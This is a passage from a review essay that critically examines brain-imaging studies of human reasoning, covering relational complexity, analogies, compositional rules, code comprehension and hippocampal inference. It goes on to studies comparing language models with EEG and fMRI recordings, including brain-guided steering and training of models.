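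The EEG data also separate complexity from effort better than the fMRI maps do. The effort matrix never significantly matched the unfiltered EEG signal. When Robinson and colleagues split the signal into frequency bands, complexity matched the alpha and beta rhythms (8 to 12 and 13 to 30 cycles per second) for about two seconds, while effort matched them only briefly. Complexity also explained more of what the EEG and fMRI matrices had in common, even after the researchers removed the part that effort could explain. But the response times left out most of people's thinking, so this step may not have removed all of the effect of effort, and what remained could be mistaken for an effect of complexity. Robinson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wen and Egner in which patterns in the multiple-demand network varied with effort even though every arithmetic problem required the same number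 of relations.

Even if effort doesn't explain the match, it can't show how the brain represents the relations themselves, because the complexity matrix is based only on the number of relations in each puzzle. The matrix treats all the hardest puzzles as alike, whatever their rows and columns contain. The match also may not require a distinct pattern for each level of complexity. Average activity in the frontoparietal network rose with complexity, and unless the analysis removed such differences, an area whose voxels all became more active on harder puzzles would fit the matrix well.

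People whose brain patterns fit the complexity matrix better were, if anything, less accurate. The correlations were about −0.3 in two brain networks and in the beta rhythm, though they wouldn't be significant after correction for the number of tests. If these patterns helped people combine relations, we might expect people with a better fit to be more accurate. The effort matrix showed no such relationship with accuracy, which counts against the explanation that weaker solvers had to try harder.

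Planned movements are unlikely to explain these results, because the possible answers appeared only on a later screen and the researchers varied the shapes. Wording can't explain them either, since the puzzles had no words. Eye movements are more of a concern, because harder puzzles require people to check more rows and columns, and visual areas also matched the complexity matrix strongly. The fMRI scores are also somewhat too high. When the researchers repeated the analysis with cross-validation, the fit weakened, though the map of the best-fitting areas stayed much the same.

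### Analogies between words

Solving an analogy requires working out what the relation is and applying it to something else, not just knowing how many relations there are. One simple proposal for how this could work comes from word2vec, a program that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it in text. For "teacher is to chalk as mechanic is to ___", computing mechanic + chalk − teacher gives a vector close to the one for "wrench".

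Wu, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Analogy-Related Information Can Be Accessed by Simple Addition and Subtraction*, tried the same arithmetic on fMRI patterns. They analysed data from 13 people who read 45 words one at a time and formed a mental image of each, without solving any analogies. The words covered 15 themes, such as teaching and repairing, with one person, one place and one tool each. The researchers wanted to know whether ordinary word meanings already have a format that would make analogies easy to compute.

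The arithmetic works if each pattern is roughly the sum of a part for the word's category and a part for its theme. Then

mechanic + chalk − teacher = (person + repairing) + (tool + teaching) − (person + teaching) = tool + repairing

which is the pattern for "wrench". The 45 words give 1,260 analogy questions. For each question, Wu and colleagues calculated the predicted pattern and ranked the candidate words by how closely their real patterns matched it. They scaled the ranks so that a perfect score is 1 and chance is 0.5. These are the results when they used the 100 voxels with the most consistent responses across runs:

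| What the test looked for | Candidates | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The missing word, among all remaining words | 42 | 0.525 |
| The category of the missing word | 3 | 0.548 |
| The theme, using words from the unused category | 14 | 0.517 |
| The missing word, among words in its category | 14 | 0.515 |
| The missing word or the other word from its theme, such as "wrench" or "garage" | 2 | 0.517 |

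All five scores are significantly above chance, but the effects are tiny. A score of 0.525 means the right word ranked about one place higher in a list of 42 than it would by chance. In the last test, the predicted pattern was closer to the right word in only 51.7 per cent of the questions. The theme result is also fragile, since it was significant only with 200 voxels or fewer. When the researchers analysed nine left-hemisphere regions separately, theme was not clearly significant in any of them after correction, though two parietal regions were borderline.

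It is also unclear how much the subtraction contributes. "Mechanic" shares a theme with "wrench", and "chalk" shares a category with it, so adding their patterns should produce one that resembles the pattern for "wrench". Comparing mechanic − teacher + chalk with mechanic + chalk would show whether subtracting "teacher" improves the match. Without that comparison, the result may only mean that words with related meanings evoke slightly similar patterns.

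People pressed a button only when an occasional question followed a word, so movements and the difficulty of the analogies can't explain the scores. But the questions asked whether the previous word was a person, a building or a tool, which may have led people to think about the categories. The tool words were also rarer, occurring about 8 times per million words of text, compared with about 30 for the others. Neither problem would affect the theme test, which compares words within one category, but its score was barely above chance.

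Chiang and colleagues (2021) recorded people's brain activity while they solved analogies. According to Wu and colleagues, the activity patterns correlated with a computer model's estimates of how the two words in each pair were related, for example as synonyms, opposites, or cause and effect. Decoders could also distinguish some types of relation, such as similarity and contrast, in brain areas involved in word meaning. This is more direct evidence that the brain represents relations during reasoning. But pairs with the same relation may also contain similar words, and some relations may be easier to recognise than others. A stricter test would use the same word in different relations, such as "hot" with "cold" and "hot" with "warm", and match the pairs for difficulty.

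### Rules built from simpler rules

Reasoning also requires people to combine simple statements into compound ones. The brain could represent a compound statement by combining the patterns for its parts (a compositional format) or by using a new pattern unrelated to them. A compositional format would make new combinations easier to handle because the patterns for their parts would already exist.

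Reverberi, Görgen and Haynes (2012), in *Compositionality of Rule Representations in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, tested this with fMRI. Görgen (2019), in *On Rules and Methods*, explains the design. People learned simple rules, such as "if you see a house, press left", and compound rules made of two simple ones. The two important compounds were:

- if you see a house, press left; if you see a face, press right
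- if you see a house, press right; if you see a face, press left

Both rules use the same pictures and buttons, so a decoder can distinguish them only by how the pictures and buttons are paired. On each trial, people saw an arbitrary symbol for one of the rules and had to remember the rule for several seconds before a picture appeared. The researchers analysed brain activity during this delay. Each rule had two symbols, and they trained the decoder on trials with one symbol and tested it on trials with the other, so that it couldn't succeed by recognising the symbol.

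Decoders could identify the compound rules from activity in the left parietal cortex and the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, an area on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe. The researchers then trained a classifier only on simple rules, for example to distinguish "house, left" from "house, right", and tested it on the compound rules. It performed above chance in the right prefrontal area, as did a classifier trained on compound rules and tested on simple ones, which suggests that the two kinds of rules have partly similar activity patterns there. The researchers found no evidence of such transfer in the parietal cortex.

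This result supports a compositional format only in a fairly weak sense, because a decoder can transfer even if just a small part of the compound pattern resembles the simple rule. The apparent difference between the two areas is also uncertain, since the parietal cortex might use another format or its signal might have been too weak for the decoder to transfer.

A planned movement shouldn't help the decoder, because each compound rule is equally likely to require either button. However, people might simplify the rule to "left for houses, the other button for faces", and think mainly about the first half. The pattern would then resemble a simple rule about houses even if the brain never combined two patterns. The researchers discouraged this by giving people little time to respond and including some pictures that required no response. Görgen also argues that the decoder couldn't have transferred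 between simple and compound rules if people had used such shortcuts. But if people thought only about houses, a decoder trained on house rules would transfer more easily. It would be more convincing if decoders trained on house rules and those trained on face rules transferred equally well. Görgen reports that people did favour one rule in an early version of another experiment, where they had to apply two rules in a set order. They prepared for the first rule, and the resulting motor signals confounded the analysis.

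The two compounds should be about equally difficult, but they may not be for every person. In 2013 Todd and colleagues argued that decoders in studies like this one might detect differences in response time instead of rules. Görgen and colleagues didn't check for this in the original study, but they did in two later experiments. They found no correlation between how well they could decode a person's rules and how much that person's response times differed between the rules. Görgen also now recommends dividing the data differently. In the original rule analysis, the training and test patterns had different symbols but came from the same runs, so the timing of the trials could have influenced both.

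Another objection, from Cole, Etzel and colleagues (2011) in *Rapid transfer of abstract rules to novel contexts*, is that the two halves of these compound rules are independent, so people never have to integrate them. If a house appears, they can ignore the half about faces. But a person who reasons with "if the oven is on, the light is on" needs both halves and the connection between them.

In Cole and colleagues' own experiment, people had to use all the parts together to answer. Each task combined a property to judge, such as sweetness, with a decision rule, such as whether two items are the same, and a finger to respond with. Classifiers could identify the parts from activity in lateral prefrontal cortex, even in combinations that people had never seen before. This is stronger evidence for a format with reusable parts, although the parts are instructions for a task and not premises of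 an argument. In a follow-up, *The Behavioral Relevance of Task Information in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, people switched between 64 such tasks, 60 of them new. Activity patterns in three left frontal regions distinguished correct trials from errors. The regions may therefore help people apply the rules, but people also make more errors when they aren't paying attention, and inattention could weaken the patterns even if the patterns don't affect the answers.

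Experiments on monkeys have given mixed results. Görgen cites recordings in which prefrontal neurons seemed to use separate codes for combinations of items. But the review *Cognitive Control* describes monkeys that learned three tasks with shared parts, such as judging a colour. Their neurons showed similar activity patterns for a shared part in different tasks, most clearly in the lateral prefrontal cortex.

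Researchers can also look for the result of a combination instead of its parts. *Abstract rule generalization for composing novel meaning recruits a frontoparietal control network* used invented words such as "short-kla", in which an ending changes the meaning of a familiar word. In RSA, activity in left frontal and parietal areas associated with language reflected the new meanings people had worked out. Similar wording probably doesn't explain this result, because a matrix based on the familiar parts, in which "short-kla" resembles "small-kla", didn't account for it. However, people were working out the meanings of words rather than drawing conclusions from premises.

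Studies of logical connectives come closer to deduction. Seyed-Allaei and Reverberi had people remember statements such as "there is a fork and there is a knife" or "if there is a fork, there is a knife", and evaluate them against new facts. Because the nouns stay the same, a decoder can't use them to tell the statements apart. But the connectives are different words and can differ in difficulty. In *Compositional Recombination relies on a Distributed Cortico-Cerebellar Network*, people were 17 to 19 percentage points more accurate with the rule "both" than with "not both". A decoder that distinguishes these rules might therefore be detecting how hard people are working.

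### Computer code and the search for rules

Programmers have to work out the consequences of an "if" in code much as people do with conditional statements. Liu, Kim and colleagues, in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* (2020), scanned 15 programmers with an average of 11 years of experience. On each trial, they read a five-line Python function for 24 seconds. They then saw an input, worked out what the function would do with it, and judged whether a proposed output was correct. Half of the functions used "if" to do something only under a certain condition, and half used "for" to repeat an operation.

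A classifier could tell "for" functions from "if" functions with 67.4 per cent accuracy in a parietal area, 64.7 per cent in the lateral prefrontal cortex and 68.4 per cent in the back of the left middle temporal gyrus, compared with 50 per cent by chance. It reached only 55.7 per cent in early visual cortex, so the look of the text probably doesn't explain all of the difference. The classifier might still have detected the meanings of the words "for" and "if" instead of what the functions do. The experiment also included scrambled functions, which contain the same words in an order that makes no sense. If a classifier trained on real functions also worked on scrambled ones, it would probably be detecting the words.

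Difficulty is another possible explanation, because people took longer to respond after "for" functions (1.85 seconds) than after "if" functions (1.60 seconds), although they answered correctly in 92 per cent of trials for both types. The button they pressed is a less likely explanation, because "true" was the right answer in half of the trials with real code.

Liu and colleagues also compared the areas that responded more to real code than to scrambled code with the areas that responded to other tasks. In the logic task, people judged whether two statements were consistent, such as "if either not Z or not Y then X" and "if not X then both Z and Y". The code areas overlapped more with the logic areas than with the areas for arithmetic, language or a simple task in which people ignored distracting digits. The logic problems were harder than the language problems used as their baseline. People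 answered 82 per cent of them correctly, compared with 98 per cent of the language problems. But difficulty alone explains the overlap poorly, because people responded faster to real code than to scrambled code, and if the code areas responded only to effort, they should have overlapped just as much with the areas for the distraction task.

Even complete overlap wouldn't show that code and logic use the same format, because two tasks can activate the same voxels in different patterns. Liu and colleagues point out that "if" has different meanings in logic and code. In logic, "if P then Q" leaves open what happens when P is false, while in Python the instruction doesn't run when P is false unless the program specifies otherwise. An experimenter could train a decoder to distinguish conditional statements from other statements in logic and then test it on code. If the decoder also worked on code,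 and difficulty was matched, this would be much better evidence of a shared format than overlapping activity.

In these experiments, people apply rules they are given. Furlan, Babcock and Vallesi (2018), in *Decoding rule search domain in the left inferior frontal gyrus*, studied people who had to find the rule. Thirteen participants saw a stream of letters at different positions on a screen. Sometimes the letters formed words, and sometimes the positions formed a geometric figure. A decoder could identify from activity in the left prefrontal cortex which kind of rule people were looking for or had found. This suggests that the area doesn't process all inductive problems in the same way. But people probably attended to the letters in one condition and to the positions in the other, and the decoder could have used this difference even if the process of finding a rule was the same.

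### Inferred relations and the hippocampus

Neither of these experiments shows how the brain represents a relation that a person has inferred but never observed. In the height problem, the brain might use an imagined line or link the two premises through Bea.

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, is a plausible place to look for either format. Some of its neurons respond when an animal is in a particular place, and *The hippocampus as a generative model* describes the long-standing view that the hippocampus builds maps of physical and abstract spaces. Rodents need it for transitive inference, according to *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*. The human hippocampus is also active during such inferences.

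*Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice* gives evidence for the linking format. In this study, 22 people and a group of mice learned that a sound went with a visual cue and, separately, that the visual cue led to an outcome. They then heard the sound alone and had to infer the outcome. When they inferred correctly, hippocampal activity during the sound resembled the activity that the visual cue had produced, which suggests that the brain retrieved the visual cue to link the sound to the outcome. Because one cue was heard and the other seen, physical resemblance between them can't explain the similar patterns. However, both cues predict the same outcome, so the shared pattern could partly reflect the expected outcome. Experimenters can check this by using two visual cues that lead to the same outcome and testing whether the sound brings back the one it was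 paired with.

Other experiments have found signs of a spatial format outside the hippocampus. In 2020 Alfred and colleagues had people infer orders from separate comparisons, with content that ranged from visibly spatial to abstract. RSA found patterns that reflected these orders in the superior parietal and anterior prefrontal cortex, with similar results across types of content. Since the parietal area is also important for spatial tasks, this supports the idea that people arrange even abstract items in something like a space. But people usually compare distant items more easily than neighbouring ones, and often remember items at the ends better. RSA could pick up these differences in difficulty, so the strongest design would make items at different positions equally easy to judge.

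The most detailed evidence about format comes from single neurons. In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) recorded from the hippocampus, amygdala, medial frontal cortex and ventral temporal cortex of patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The patients learned by trial and error which of two buttons to press for each picture they saw. From time to time, the correct responses all reversed without warning. A patient who had understood this could infer the change from one mistake and respond correctly to the other pictures straight away, instead of relearning the response to each picture separately.

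To respond this way, the patients had to keep track of which of the two sets of responses was currently correct, though nothing on the screen showed it. Courellis and colleagues tested whether a decoder for this hidden variable worked on pictures left out of its training, the same test of an abstract format that Fascianelli and colleagues used on monkeys. In the hippocampus, several variables, including the hidden one, had an abstract format at the same time, but only once patients had learned to make the inference. The other areas did not show this combination. Patients who learned from verbal instructions developed a format similar to that of patients who learned by trial and error.

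This format would be useful for inference. If the activity that marks a reversal is the same for every picture, a mistake on one picture can update the responses to all of them. In the example with voxels a, b and k·ab, a would be the current set of responses, b would be the picture, and k would be small.

The pictures can't explain the result, since patients saw the same ones before and after each reversal. Movement isn't a simple explanation either, because each button was correct for some pictures both before and after. Difficulty is harder to rule out, because patients who make the inference also make fewer mistakes and may be more attentive or confident, which could make the variables easier to decode in general. That would less easily explain why decoders began to transfer across pictures only in the hippocampus, though a stronger signal can make transfer easier to detect. The researchers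 recorded the neurons without altering their activity, so the study doesn't establish that the patients needed this format.

### Replications and points of agreement

The best-replicated result is that decoders can identify the rule a person is using from activity in the lateral frontal cortex. Reverberi, Görgen and Haynes found this again in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex in their second experiment in 2012, which used letters as responses so that people couldn't plan a movement. Pischedda, Görgen and colleagues, in *Neural Representations of Hierarchical Rule Sets*, found it for simple rules and for higher-level rules that determine when the simple ones apply. Many of the same researchers worked on all three experiments, but Görgen also describes an independent 2011 study by Woolgar and colleagues that found rules in similar frontal and parietal areas, using different rules and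 the same precaution against recognising symbols.

The other details were less consistent. The second experiment in 2012 found rules in the temporal cortex instead of the parietal cortex, and Görgen suggests that the switch from buttons to letters may be responsible. The order in which people planned to apply two rules could be decoded from the putamen, a structure deep in the brain, and from the premotor cortex, but not from the ventrolateral prefrontal area that held the rules. So even a small change to a task can change where a decoder finds information, and the brain may hold different parts of a plan in different places.

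There is less support for the claims about format. The experiments by Reverberi and colleagues and by Cole and colleagues both indicate that the frontal cortex reuses patterns for parts of a task. *Neural traces of composite tasks in complex task representation* (2026) also found traces of simpler tasks in neural activity during complex ones. These experiments used different methods, and none repeats the transfer from simple to compound rules with the original design. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) still described evidence about how the brain implements compositionality as scarce.

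For computer code, a study by Ivanova and colleagues, published alongside Liu and colleagues' paper, also found frontal and parietal activity and little overlap with language areas. It replicates the finding about which areas respond to code, but not Liu and colleagues' decoder that distinguished "for" from "if". Furlan and colleagues repeated their own decoding experiment two years later with the same 13 people, which shows that the result is stable in those people but not how common it is in others.

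Repeating the other experiments in larger groups would help most where the effects are small, as with the analogy scores, but it wouldn't remove confounds.

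## Comparing language models with brain recordings made during reasoning

In the experiments described so far, researchers compared brain activity with labels or matrices they had made themselves, such as the number of relations in a puzzle. They can also compare it with the activations of a language model given the same material. In most of these comparisons, people read sentences or listen to stories, but in a few recent ones they work on reasoning problems.

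### Abstract patterns and EEG

Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, recorded EEG and eye movements from 25 people as they completed sequences of eight icons by choosing the missing last icon from four options. Each sequence followed one of eight patterns, such as ABBACDDC, in which the first and fourth icons are the same, and so are the second and third. Eight language models got the same sequences as words, such as "star" and "guitar".

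People chose correctly 83 per cent of the time. The three largest models, with about 70 billion parameters each, scored between 75 and 82 per cent. The other five averaged about 18 per cent, which is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

To build the brain's dissimilarity matrix, the researchers took the 600 ms of EEG after each time a person's gaze landed on an icon in the sequence, and averaged these windows. They also averaged across the 17 frontal electrodes, so the "pattern of activity" here is the shape of a voltage curve over time. For each model, they used the activations at the words of the sequence, in the layer that best separated the eight patterns. They chose this layer, usually near the middle of the model, without looking at the EEG.

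Across the 28 pairs formed by the eight patterns, the frontal EEG matrix correlated with the models' matrices at 0.609 on average. Only about 1 per cent of the 40,320 ways to relabel the patterns matched the models as well as the true labels did (p = 0.010). The correlation was 0.162 for the EEG just before people responded and 0.024 for the EEG before the trial began, and neither was significant. People's own matrices didn't resemble one another just before the response, so no model could have matched them all, and the low correlation there doesn't show that people and models diverge at that point.

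The figure of 0.609 is for the average of 24 people's matrices, which excludes one person with too little usable data. For individual people, the average correlation with the models was 0.188. A person's matrix correlated at 0.238 with the average of everyone else's, so the models matched a person nearly as well as other people did. But with only 28 pairs, high correlations can arise by chance. Before the trial began, the EEG over the temporal lobes correlated with the models at 0.459, even though people couldn't have known which pattern was coming. The agreement among the eight models is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the researchers compared all of them with the same brain matrix.

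Some patterns are also visibly more repetitive than others. ABBAABBA has two different icons, while ABCDEEDC has five. A repeated icon may evoke a different brain response from a new one, and a repeated word also affects a language model's activations. Both systems could therefore treat repetitive sequences as alike without representing the rule. Pinier and colleagues note that some pairs with the same number of icons contribute to the match, but accept that this doesn't rule out visual complexity as an explanation. Their eight patterns are too few to settle the question, because a permutation test that exchanged only patterns with the same number of icons would have 24 relabellings and a lowest possible p-value of 0.04.

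Eye movements might also explain the match. The researchers removed the electrical signals that moving eyes produce, and they argue that any remaining signal can't explain the match because electrodes further back on the head also matched the models. But eye movements also change brain activity. If someone looks at an icon for only 300 ms, the second half of the 600 ms window contains the response to the next icon, so the shape of the curve will differ between patterns whenever looking times do. A matrix based only on how long each person looked at the icons correlated with that person's frontal EEG at 0.222, slightly more than the models' 0.188. (This comparison favours looking times because they come from the same person and trials as the EEG.) Pinier and colleagues call for a test of whether the match remains after accounting for where and how long people look. As with response times,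 though, this correction might also remove some real effects of reasoning.

The models matched the EEG whether or not they could do the task. Their average correlations with individual people ranged only from 0.154 to 0.208, and the two most accurate models didn't have the highest scores across brain regions. These results are compatible with the researchers' conclusion that people and models share some representational structure, because a model may represent a pattern and still fail to complete it. But the match probably reflects reading the sequence more than working out the missing icon.

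### Deduction and fMRI

*Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026) compared models with people doing deductions. It used existing fMRI recordings of ten adults working on 70 problems. Each problem had three premises and a conclusion, and people pressed one of two buttons to indicate whether the conclusion followed. In 36 problems, the premises were about categories. For example, if all blons are pink, all pink things are young, and Ken is a blon, then Ken is pink. The other 34 were transitive inferences about imaginary characters. The invented words made it harder for people and models to rely on prior knowledge.

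People got 86 per cent of the problems right. The ten models, which had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, got 71 to 97 per cent right.

The researchers applied a functional localiser to each model, selecting the units that responded more when the model had to judge a conclusion than when it only had to read premises. They used a similar contrast to select voxels within the areas that Prado and colleagues had linked to deduction. They then fitted an encoding model and divided its correlations by a noise ceiling based on how well other people's recordings predicted the same voxels.

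The average score was about 76 per cent across all 70 problems, but only about 27 per cent within each type. Xiao and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the explainable variance, but they are ratios of correlations. Squaring them gives the shares of variance, about 58 and 7 per cent.

The gap matters because a model can get a high score across both types by distinguishing only between the types. Suppose a voxel's response averages 2 for category problems and 1 for transitive ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each type. If we predict 2 for every category problem and 1 for every transitive one, our predictions will correlate with the responses at 0.71, even though they don't distinguish any two problems of the same type. Xiao and colleagues found that activity in both the brains and the models partly separated the two types, and they attribute most of the higher score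 to this separation.

The two problem types differ in wording and in how long people take to answer, so the separation between them may not reflect different kinds of reasoning. The analysis may also have added to the separation, because the researchers estimated the fMRI responses separately for each type, using a different response time for each. Even models with random weights scored above zero across all problems, though close to zero within each type.

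So the 27 per cent is better evidence that people and models share something beyond the type of problem. But problems of the same type still differed in whether the conclusion contained "not" and whether it was correct. The researchers took the models' activations from the last token before the answer, and people's brain activity from a judgement that ended with a button press. Part of the score could therefore come from a signal for "true" or "false" in both systems.

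The scores also give only limited support for a special link between the models and the deduction areas. For each problem type, these areas scored higher than the multiple-demand network, but they scored significantly higher than the language network only for category problems. The statistical tests treated the ten models as the sample, so a low p-value suggests that other models would give the same result with these ten people, but not that another ten people would.

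### Steering models with fMRI

Xiao and colleagues then used the recordings to change the models' answers. They started with problems that a model got wrong and a person got right. Let r be the model's activations in one layer, v the person's fMRI pattern for the problem, and W the weights that predict fMRI patterns from activations. In one version of the method, the activations move in the direction

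Wᵀ(v − Wr)

The difference in brackets is the part of the person's pattern that the prediction Wr misses, and Wᵀ converts it into a change in activations. (The default version reduces the angle between v and Wr, which gives similar directions.) The researchers changed the activations in small steps across the middle half of the layers. They checked the answer every five steps and stopped once it was correct or after 200 steps.

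This method leaves out the constant that a regression normally adds to its predictions. Without the constant, the method adds the same shift to the model's activations for every problem of a given type, regardless of the person's brain activity on that problem. Steering worked better with this shift than without it, but the shift had little effect when the researchers combined it with random data. The method therefore does more than make the model's activations resemble the person's brain activity.

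For six models, the method corrected every wrong answer. But the only possible answers were "true" and "false", so any change that flipped a wrong answer made it right, and the researchers used the correct answer to decide when to stop. They also counted a problem as solved if the recordings from any one of the ten people worked. Individual people's recordings succeeded in 52 to 86 per cent of cases. If ten people each had an independent 52 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time. The real successes overlap, and not everyone solved every problem, but pooling still makes a very high success rate much easier to reach.

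The same procedure can turn right answers into wrong ones. The researchers limited the size of each change to a multiple of the typical distance between one problem's activations and the average over all problems. On problems the models had already solved, the procedure flipped 1.6 per cent of the answers when the limit was one such distance and 37.6 per cent when it was ten. They argue that this doesn't count against the method, because moving a correct answer toward a person's brain pattern could either strengthen or weaken it. But on a new problem, nobody would know in advance whether the answer needed flipping.

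Pooling and repeated attempts can't explain the whole effect, so something in the recordings helps. The researchers ran two controls with similar advantages. One replaced the fMRI patterns with random data, and the other tried as many random directions as there were people. Both corrected fewer answers than the real patterns did, especially when only small changes were allowed. Patterns from the deduction areas also worked better than patterns from the multiple-demand or language networks.

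The useful information in the recordings may be the answer itself. The researchers used only recordings of people who had answered correctly, so each recording probably contains signals from planning the correct button press. The deduction areas they studied included parts of the precentral gyrus, which contains the brain's main motor area. The contrast used to select voxels would also favour motor signals, because people had to press a button when judging a conclusion but not when reading the premises. Random data contain no information about the answer, so comparing the recordings with random data can't test this explanation. A better control would replace each recording with one from a different problem that has the same answer. If the method worked equally well with these replacements, it would not depend on how the person had solved that particular problem.

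The results on new problems are more persuasive because the researchers had no brain recordings for them. They averaged the successful changes for each problem type and added the average to the models' activations on problems with different words. Accuracy rose in four of the six models, while random directions didn't help. The researchers suggest that the other two models made too few errors to provide a reliable direction. However, a fixed direction could raise accuracy by correcting a bias. If a model answers "true" too often, shifting its answers toward "false" will raise its score on a test with equal numbers of each, even if the model reasons no better. Reporting accuracy separately for true and false conclusions would show whether the gains came from correcting such a bias.

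Xiao and colleagues also trained ten models on the problems used in the scanner. In one condition they trained each model only to give the correct answers, and in the other they also rewarded it for making Wr more similar to v on problems it got wrong. Adding the brain data raised accuracy on new problems by an average of 2.2 percentage points more than training on the answers alone, with a range from 0.5 to 6.4. Mistral-7B gained 13.2 points on arguments with "if" and "or", though this figure compares the best of five runs in each condition.

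Adding random data also improved on training with answers alone, but by less, so part of the gain came from the extra training signal rather than the content of the brain recordings. When the researchers replaced the fMRI patterns with a code for the correct answer, the models did no better than with random data. This counts against the button-press explanation, at least for the training results. The trained models didn't consistently predict the fMRI data better than before, so brain recordings can be useful for training without making a model more brain-like by the usual measure.

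The researchers repeated the experiment with recordings from 20 other people, who judged whether two pairs of images differed in the same attribute. Five models read descriptions of the images. Steering corrected about 80 per cent of the models' errors, again more than the controls did, and the brain data again improved training. The effect is therefore less likely to depend on one dataset, but these participants, like the first group, answered by pressing buttons.

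### Removing simpler information first

Neither study fully separates reasoning from simpler properties of the problems. *Far from the Shallow* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tries to do this by removing simpler information from a model's activations before using them to predict brain activity.

They used Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 48 layers, and looked for the layer at which probes stopped improving on each of three tests. Probes for grammar levelled off at layer 6, probes for the meanings of concepts at layer 20, and probes for simple inferences at layer 30. The inferences were about inherited properties. For example, someone who learns that a wug is a robin can infer that a wug has wings.

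The researchers then trained a ridge regression to predict the activations at layer 30 from those at layer 20, and subtracted its predictions:

reasoning part = layer 30 − (prediction from layer 20)

They obtained a meaning part by subtracting from layer 20 what layer 6 predicted, and a grammar part by subtracting from layer 6 what the initial word vectors predicted. Before the subtraction, the activations at layers 20 and 30 had an average cosine similarity of 0.75, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Afterward, no two parts had a similarity above 0.045. A probe on the reasoning part did about as well as before on the inference test, but much worse on grammar and meaning.

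The brain recordings came from nine patients who had electrodes inside the skull and listened to a 30-minute podcast. The reasoning part predicted some of their brain activity, including activity in frontal and visual areas outside the language network. Its predictions were best about 362 ms after the start of a word, later than those of the other parts. But the initial word vectors and the grammar part gave the highest correlations, and they dominated the predictions when the researchers used the model's full activations. This fits the bias toward simple features that Lampinen and colleagues found in artificial neural networks.

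The patients were following a story and had no problems to solve. "Reasoning" here means whatever layer 30 contains that a linear formula can't predict from layer 20. This could include information about the next word, or about meanings that depend on a longer stretch of the story. We would also expect a late peak from almost any process that follows word recognition. One test would be to take a later layer, past the point where the inference probes stop improving, and subtract what layer 30 predicts of it. If the remainder predicted the same brain activity at the same time, the effect wouldn't be specific to inference. Another test would be to compare points in the story where listeners have to infer something with points where they don't.

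### Simple features that inflate scores

Studies of ordinary reading show how much of a model's high score simple features can explain. Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. The best model, GPT-2 XL, accounted for all the explainable variance in one set. They took this as evidence that the brain, like the model, may be optimised to predict the next word. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same recordings.

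One problem was that earlier studies had randomly assigned sentences from the main dataset to the training and test sets. People in that dataset had read short passages one sentence at a time, so a test sentence usually had neighbours from its own passage in the training set. Because fMRI signals change slowly, neighbouring sentences produce similar recordings whatever they mean. Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor using only information about which sentences were close together in the same passage. It scored higher than GPT-2 XL and accounted for 82 and 63 per cent of what GPT-2 XL explained in the dataset's two experiments. When they kept each passage entirely in one set, the middle layers of GPT-2 XL went from predicting worst to predicting best.

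Even with whole passages held out, simple features (sentence length, position in the passage and a fixed vector for each word) accounted for 81 and 90 per cent of what GPT-2 XL explained. For an untrained copy of the model, length and position alone accounted for 98 and 100 per cent. Feghhi and colleagues accept that context might contribute more in datasets with more recordings from each person.

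*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), a newer study of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French, reaches a similar conclusion. Language models predicted brain activity in all three languages, but neither how predictable the words were nor how much a layer compressed its information explained which layers predicted best. The researchers suggest that the prediction scores may mostly reflect word meanings that models and brains share.

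*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) gives some reason to think that the match between language models and brain responses is more than superficial. The study rewrote a model's activations as a small number of active features, drawn from a list of 32,000 that ranged from general to very specific. The general features best predicted fMRI responses in eight people who listened to 200 sentences. If the match came from quirks of the model, we would expect specific features to matter more. However, one number, the average improbability of the words according to the model, was enough to predict the responses of some voxels, and two of the features that often predicted responses tracked sentence length.

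A similar analysis would help with the deduction recordings. Researchers could first predict each voxel's activity from the problem type, the presence of "not", the number of premises needed and the correct answer, and then measure how much adding a language model improves the prediction.

### Who did what to whom

A model that matched the brain only on word meanings would be a poor guide to reasoning, because sentences with the same words can support different conclusions, as "Ann is taller than Bea" and "Bea is taller than Ann" do. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, tested whether models and brains represent such differences similarly. They scanned 30 people reading 108 sentences, which were divided into six groups. Sentences in the same group shared many words, but some swapped the roles of the people or things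 they described. For example, one group included "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, transformers matched the language network about as well as a model that averaged the vectors of the words. Most pairs have different words, so this comparison couldn't distinguish transformers from the averaging model. The results differed for the 918 pairs within groups. The table shows how well each model's similarities correlated with those in the language network and with ratings from 502 other people.

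| Model | Brain activity | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of the relations in the sentence | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word vectors for each role | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The values are negative because these models represent sentences with swapped roles similarly, but those sentences evoke rather different brain activity. The last two models, which represent roles explicitly, fit the brain data better.

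However, people's ratings barely correlated with the brain activity, although people plainly understand who did what to whom. The brain data may therefore reflect only part of how people understand a sentence, and a model that fits the data poorly may still represent the sentence's meaning well. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the sentence pairs, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any model in the table. The last model in the table relies on GPT-4 to identify the roles.

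These results are compatible if roles take up only a small part of a transformer's activations, because RSA mostly reflects the strongest signals, which here would be the words. Fodor and colleagues also emphasise that transformers represent roles but seem to organise whole-sentence meaning differently from the brain. According to *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026), the five transformers in the average were ERNIE 2.0, AMRBart, SentBERT, DefSent and OpenAI's embeddings, none of which is a chatbot. But most layers of Llama 3, a more recent model, also had negative correlations.

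### Predicting the model from the brain

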